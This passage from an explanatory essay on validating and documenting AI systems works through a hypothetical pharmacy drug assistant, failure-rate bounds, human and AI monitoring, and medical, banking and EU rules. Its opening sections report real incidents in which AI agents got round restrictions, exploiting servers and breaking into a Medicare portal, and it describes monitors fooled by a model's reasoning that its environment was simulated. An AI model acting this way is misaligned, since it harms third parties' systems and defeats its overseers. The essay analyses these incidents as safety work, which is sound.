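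Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of such actions. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Each step made the next possible, and the last went far beyond scientific analysis. A test in which the tool worked would never have led to these actions.

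Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This complicates the argument that recovery makes agents safer. Trying another way when something fails lets an agent repair a mistake or cope with a broken tool, but it can also lead the agent to bypass a restriction that someone imposed on purpose. The false tip seems to have a different cause. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

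Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often.

#### The Medicare portal

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent was asked to research medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

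OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

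A human researcher would probably have used the published figures or asked for the rest, and so would never have had to decide what to try after failing to get closed data. The agent created that situation through its own actions. Information Age's timeline of the breach and the weeks after it mentions no earlier test of an agent in such a situation. OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so apparently nothing stopped the agent or raised an effective alarm at the time.

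#### Rare situations and rare failures

Four separate and more serious incidents, which Anthropic assessed in a September report, provide better evidence about prior testing. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that asked them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits.

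Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four, which involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. That rate probably understates how readily the model would attack a real system, because most of the transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to do so. When Anthropic recreated the situation of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

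The failure was common once the rare situation arose. The recreated exercise was a simulation, and the models usually wrote that it was one before acting, so the 80% and 30% figures are uncertain guides to what they would do on the real internet. Still, anyone who sets up a similar exercise with the same mistake should expect a risk far above one in 69 million. The same applies to the pharmacy chain if its records resemble those on which the assistant fails.

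### Can permissions and human approval make an imperfect agent acceptable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. One that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the code before using it. They therefore partly agree with the many people who would say that agents don't need to be perfect, since companies already employ fallible people and manage the risk by restricting access, keeping backups and requiring a second signature.

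The reply is good, and the incidents mostly support it. A reviewer who saw that an agent was about to send a murder tip, or run commands on a government server, would almost certainly have stopped it. A technical block on submitting forms would also have prevented the false tip. Anthropic has since built software that blocked all the October cases in tests, but because those cases prompted the software, this is weak evidence that it will catch different ones. The company has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

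Permissions work better as a list of what the agent may do than as a list of what it may not. The Philadelphia instructions listed prohibitions, so they failed on the first harmful action that nobody had thought of. If the pharmacy's software lets the assistant renew only existing prescriptions, at the existing dose, for no more than a month's supply, it blocks any other order the assistant tries to place. However, the assistant then can't help a patient whose dose has just changed. Permissions can also fail, as they did in the September incidents, when the models were supposed to have no internet access.

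Actions are easiest to reverse inside the organisation that runs the agent. The pharmacy can keep old versions of its records and hold each order for an hour before sending it, but it can't take back a message to a doctor. The Philadelphia tip didn't harm the investigation largely because it was caught by the website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control. Someone also has to notice an action before they can undo it. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, so neither case met the low-stakes condition that feedback should arrive faster than harm accumulates.

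Human approval is the strongest of these safeguards when only a few important actions need it, and it becomes weaker as the number grows. In Anthropic's search, a first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. One person working full-time would need about 77 years to read those at one minute each, so the company had Claude review them instead. Someone who has to approve all 500 steps of a task will tend to stop reading carefully. Asking for approval only on risky steps is more practical, but then something has to recognise those steps, including unusual ones. People may also defer to the machine. In the study of clinicians described earlier, those who saw a wrong AI estimate made worse treatment decisions than those who had no AI.

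Using another AI as the supervisor solves the problem of volume but brings back the problem of correlated errors. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and the monitor misses one harmful attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If whatever misleads the agent also misleads the monitor, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Anthropic found an example when it tested its monitors on the September incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

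These safeguards can therefore make an imperfect agent acceptable, but only if they work on the rare occasions when the agent fails. The pharmacy could test this by requiring pharmacists to approve every renewal, slipping some deliberately wrong ones into the queue, and counting how many they stop. Catching all of 300 varied errors would support a miss rate below 1%, provided that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the assistant's own and the pharmacists were as busy as usual.

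## How should the scope of a validation be documented?

If the pharmacists catch all 300 planted errors, the pharmacy has good evidence that they catch errors of that kind at that workload. A manager who reads only "300 out of 300" two years later can't tell how hard the errors were to spot or how busy the pharmacists were, and may apply the result to a queue three times as long. The record should therefore state the test conditions alongside the score, which takes very little effort compared with the testing itself.

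### Claims that a test can show to be false

The claim "The assistant handles overdose questions safely" is hard to refute, because the developer can always decide afterwards that a bad answer was safe enough. D'Amour and colleagues use the idea of a *contract*, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. Ordinary validation supports only a contract about average performance, so they recommend testing explicitly for any other required behaviour.

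One contract for the drug assistant might be that when a message suggests someone has taken too much of a medicine, the answer begins by telling the user to call a poison line or the emergency services. A single answer that begins any other way refutes this contract, and no number of good answers can prove it. A developer can more often defend a weaker contract, that the assistant does this for at least 99% of such messages. One failure doesn't refute the weaker contract, but the 99% figure means little unless the developer also specifies where the messages come from.

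D'Amour and colleagues describe *contrastive evaluation*, along with scoring subgroups separately and testing for distribution shift. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester changes an input in a specified way and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should. For example, two messages might be identical except that one gives a child's weight as 12 kilograms and the other as 26.5 pounds. If the assistant recommends clearly different doses, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right dose.

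Contrastive tests can also reveal the cause of a failure. If the record for ChatGPT Health's crisis banner pooled the messages with and without normal test results, it would contain only a score of 50%, and readers could not tell what made the banner disappear.

### A record for the drug assistant

Suppose the assistant is still in a pilot. Adult customers of one pharmacy chain log in and ask it a million questions a month, about 1,000 of them on overdoses. A record of its validation needs nine fields, which the developer might fill in like this:

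| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and users | General information about medicines, in English, for logged-in adult customers of one pharmacy chain |
| Source and dates of test queries | Random sample of 30,000 routine questions from the pilot, January to March 2026; 300 overdose questions based on a poison line's call notes from 2025 |
| Subgroups and sample sizes | Overdose questions: 210 about adults, 90 about children |
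| Severity classes | Mild: inconvenience. Moderate: needs a doctor. Severe: could cause death or lasting injury |
| Bounds on unobserved failures | No severe errors in either set. 95% upper bounds: about 1 in 10,000 for routine questions and 1 in 100 for overdose questions |
| Searches for failures | Three pharmacists and two software testers, 200 planned hours, same access as a customer; never obtained a lethal dose |
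| Uses not tested | Users under 18, other languages, photos, forecasts about health policy, and anything else not listed as tested |
| Behaviour outside scope | Declined 46 of 50 policy questions and gave a confident number for the other four |
| Changes that require new tests | A new model or new standing instructions, a new group of users, overdose questions above 0.2% of traffic, any ability to act |

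Both bounds come from the rule of three. If the developer had pooled the two sets, the record would show no severe errors in 30,300 questions, which gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000. Applying that figure to overdose questions would overstate the evidence about them a hundredfold. The record should also state each subgroup's sample size, because the 90 questions about children support a bound of only about 1 in 30.

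At current traffic, the bounds allow up to about 100 severe errors a month on routine questions and 10 on overdose questions. Most of the harm that testing hasn't ruled out is therefore in routine questions, even though the evidence about each one is much stronger. But testing another 300 overdose questions with no severe errors would lower the combined bound by about five errors a month, while the same result on another 300 routine questions would lower it by about one.

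The overdose bound is also less reliable than the routine one, because the routine questions are a random sample of what customers asked, while the overdose questions come from people who phoned a poison line. People typing into a pharmacy's app may describe an overdose more vaguely than those callers, or not realise they are describing one. A reader can see this problem from the entry on sources, but not from the bound alone.

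### Three later requests

The health agency from the planning example asks the assistant whether overdose admissions would rise if shops could sell larger packets of painkillers. The record lists policy forecasts as untested, and none of the 30,300 graded answers is evidence about them. The assistant will probably decline to answer. If it gives a number, the agency should know that the assistant also gave numbers for four of 50 similar questions, and that nobody has checked whether those numbers were accurate.

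The developer then considers opening the assistant to the public. Suppose it expects ten million questions a month, of which 1% concern overdoses because frightened parents find the assistant through search engines. With 100,000 overdose questions a month, a bound of 1 in 100 would allow up to 1,000 severe errors instead of 10. To bring the limit back to 10, the developer would need a bound of 1 in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 test overdose questions with no severe errors. The record also shows that the tests left out children and other languages, and that the 200 hours spent searching for errors is short compared with the time a curious public will spend. The developer can still use the bound for routine questions if the public's routine questions resemble those of the pharmacy's customers.

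Finally, the pharmacy chain wants the assistant to renew prescriptions. The record is based on single answers, so its bounds can't be converted into a failure rate for a task with many steps. A new record would include counts of whole renewals and of the errors that remain when they are finished. It would also list the tools the assistant can use and the actions that need a pharmacist's approval.

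Without the record, all three would have seen only a headline accuracy of 99%.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a template for documenting much of this, the *model card*. It is a short document that accompanies a trained model, with sections for intended uses and users, results broken down by group, and out-of-scope uses. But a developer can list a use as out of scope without testing it, and then users can't learn from the card how the model will behave if they use it that way anyway.

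Large AI companies now publish longer *system cards* with major models. OpenAI's system cards for its GPT-5 models include results from an older evaluation, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To predict GPT-5.4's failure rate from those results, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line relating earlier models' results to their real failure rates. Simulated deployment still gave a better estimate in six of nine categories. A system card can therefore contain many scores and still lack the information a reader needs to estimate harm.

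### Context of use in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration defines a model's *credibility* as trust in its performance for a particular *context of use*, meaning how the model helps to answer a certain question. Under this definition, anyone who calls a model credible must also state what it is credible for. Suppose a factory uses a model to choose which vials to inspect by hand, and later uses it to choose which vials to ship without inspection. The model's accuracy may not have changed, but the second use is a new context, and a mistake there is more likely to reach a patient.

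The definitions come from January 2025 draft guidance on AI that companies use to support regulatory decisions about drugs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the guidance proposes a seven-step process for assessing a model's output for a specific context of use, taking the model's risk into account. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described the guidance as a draft in February 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) described it as non-binding in October. The guidance wouldn't cover a chatbot that answers customers' questions, because it concerns evidence that companies submit to the regulator.

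For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA is at an earlier stage. The discussion paper it released in August 2026 is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA (2026) took comments on the paper's 26 questions until 19 October. One proposal is to set expectations by the clinical significance of what a device does and how autonomously it does it, according to a summary by Katten (2026), another law firm. The pharmacy's plan to let the assistant renew prescriptions would raise both.

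### Model-risk guidance for banks

US bank supervisors have asked for records like this for longer than almost anyone. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, says that risk arises mainly because a model may contain fundamental errors or because people may use it wrongly or misunderstand its limitations. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the distinction and acknowledges that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be very risky if a bank misapplies it, but it is looser about what banks should do.

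| | Federal Reserve, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use beyond the original purpose | Essential to verify that the extension is valid | Sound practice is to consider further analysis of the new use and review existing controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, its use and practical constraints |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model works, its limitations and its key assumptions | "Adequate", for example to keep operations going and track recommendations |
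| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it |

The 2011 version is closer to what the drug assistant needs, especially on extensions and documentation for outsiders. The new version has useful advice, though, for a bank that urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. However, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

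The 2026 guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems whose uses are hardest to list in advance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that these models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it promises a request for information about them.

In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "Super Intelligence". It suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

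Of these texts, the OCC's framework gives the most specific advice on documenting untested and forbidden uses. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after any material change. It may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. These steps are all optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

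### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes firmer duties on the provider of a system it classes as high-risk. The provider has to tell organisations using the system what level of accuracy it was tested against, and include dated and signed test reports in the technical file. It also has to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider therefore can't ignore a dangerous use just because it falls outside the intended purpose. But this duty concerns foreseeable risks, so it doesn't require the provider to list everything it left untested.

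Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document the tasks they intend the model to perform and to help companies that build on it understand its capabilities and limitations. A voluntary code of practice adds commitments for models that could pose very large-scale risks. Companies that sign it agree to explain why they consider those risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. This commitment is similar to the last field of the drug assistant's record, and it is probably the most useful part of the code for anyone who wants to use a model in a new way.

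### Can anyone list the uses of a general-purpose system?

The first objection to a validation record is that general-purpose systems have no closed list of uses. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative AI can accept open-ended requests and perform many tasks, unlike conventional software, whose inputs are fairly predictable. A developer therefore could not list every untested use of a chatbot.

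But the list of tests is always finite, so the developer can mark everything else as untested by default. The developer then needs to name only the untested uses that people are likely to try or that could do serious harm. The drug assistant's entry names four such uses and has a catch-all for the rest.

The FDA's discussion paper raises a more ambitious possibility for generative AI devices, which is to test general competence instead of specific uses. Katten describes a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Medical schools don't test students on every illness, but we still trust doctors with patients unlike any they saw in training.

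The comparison with medical exams is incomplete. We know from long experience which skills go together in people, and a doctor who passes the exams rarely turns out to be unable to recognise an emergency. We are less familiar with how language models' abilities go together. The best model in the *BoardSafety* test, for example, did fairly well on ordinary scenarios but usually failed to notice missing information. A competency test is good evidence about untested uses when those uses draw on the abilities it measures, and the developer has to argue that they do.

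### Who is responsible for an excluded use?

A developer can also use the record to shift responsibility onto users, for example by writing "not for emergencies" and then blaming a parent who asks about a swallowed tablet anyway.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. The groups have an interest in this conclusion, since their members may be liable if the makers are not. But they are right about testing, because no doctor can grade 30,000 answers before using a product. Their argument is weaker when a hospital chooses the use itself, for example by linking to the assistant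 from its poisoning page against the developer's instructions.

A disclaimer can truthfully warn that validation gives no guarantee about emergencies, but it can't ensure that nobody relies on the assistant in one. If the logs contain 1,000 overdose questions a month, "not for emergencies" is only a hope about how people will use the product, and the developer should either test those questions or reliably send them elsewhere. A developer who excludes a use should therefore report how often people ask anyway and how often the system then does something safe. A developer who has neither number should get less protection from the disclaimer than one who has both.

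### Records that go out of date

A validation record describes a system at one point in time, but the system and its users change. The drug assistant's developer might build on a model that another company can update without much notice. The FDA's paper discusses monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished device. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still expects the same principles to apply.

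A validation record should state the dates it covers as well as the model version. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during those deployments, so users' changing requests may explain only part of the variation. Whatever the cause, a failure rate from March could be a poor guide to July even if the model's name is the same.

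An annual review would catch some of this, but it is better to set conditions for retesting that the developer can monitor. The assistant's record calls for new tests if overdose questions exceed 0.2% of traffic. If a hospital links to the assistant and their share rises to 10%, the developer can find out within a day. Some changes don't appear in traffic counts, so a fixed review date is still useful, even after a quiet year. The Federal Reserve noted in 2011 that validation is particularly important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data may not reflect worse conditions.

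### Details that help attackers

If the record contained the exact wording that made the assistant name a lethal dose, anyone could copy it. The developer can leave the wording out and still publish how many failures the testers found, how severe they were and how long the search took. Regulators and independent testers can see the wording in private.

An attacker can learn where to start from a statement like "We did not test other languages", but a Spanish-speaking customer can also learn not to rely on the assistant. The attacker could try Spanish in a few seconds without the record, whereas the customer has no easy way to measure the assistant's reliability. For broad gaps like this one, disclosure seems clearly better. If the developer can fix a specific flaw within a week, it makes sense to fix it before publishing it.

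### Forecasts that others can check

Most entries in a record describe past tests, but a developer can also include a forecast about real use, which later results can contradict. Suppose the drug assistant's developer forecasts before public release that no more than 1% of overdose questions will get a severely wrong answer. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 16 or more severe errors in the first 1,000 overdose questions is just under 5%. Sixteen errors would therefore be good evidence that the forecast was too optimistic, provided that someone competent grades all 1,000 answers.

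Williams and colleagues suggest that companies publish such forecasts in system cards, along with the results after release. Across 60 comparisons covering three releases, the rates predicted by their deployment simulations had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Predicting the direction of a change is harder, and the forecasts got it right 84% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

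The 21-fold error in the calculator hacking forecast is a reason to publish specific forecasts. Readers can see which forecast failed and by how much, and adjust their trust in the next one. The same evidence would not have refuted a vague assurance that the model "rarely misuses tools."

The GPT-5.4 study doesn't quite show how publishing forecasts would work. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but those forecasts included a change to the method that the team made after the model's release. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the order of events. A dated forecast in the system card would remove that need.

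Publication wouldn't reveal what the automatic grader misses, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the result. Outside experts would need to grade a sample of the answers independently.

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues also exclude OpenAI's coding agent and all traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. If the drug assistant is one of those products, even a perfect forecast for ChatGPT would be little evidence of how the assistant will answer a parent at a pharmacy counter, so its developer will have to make and check its own forecasts.
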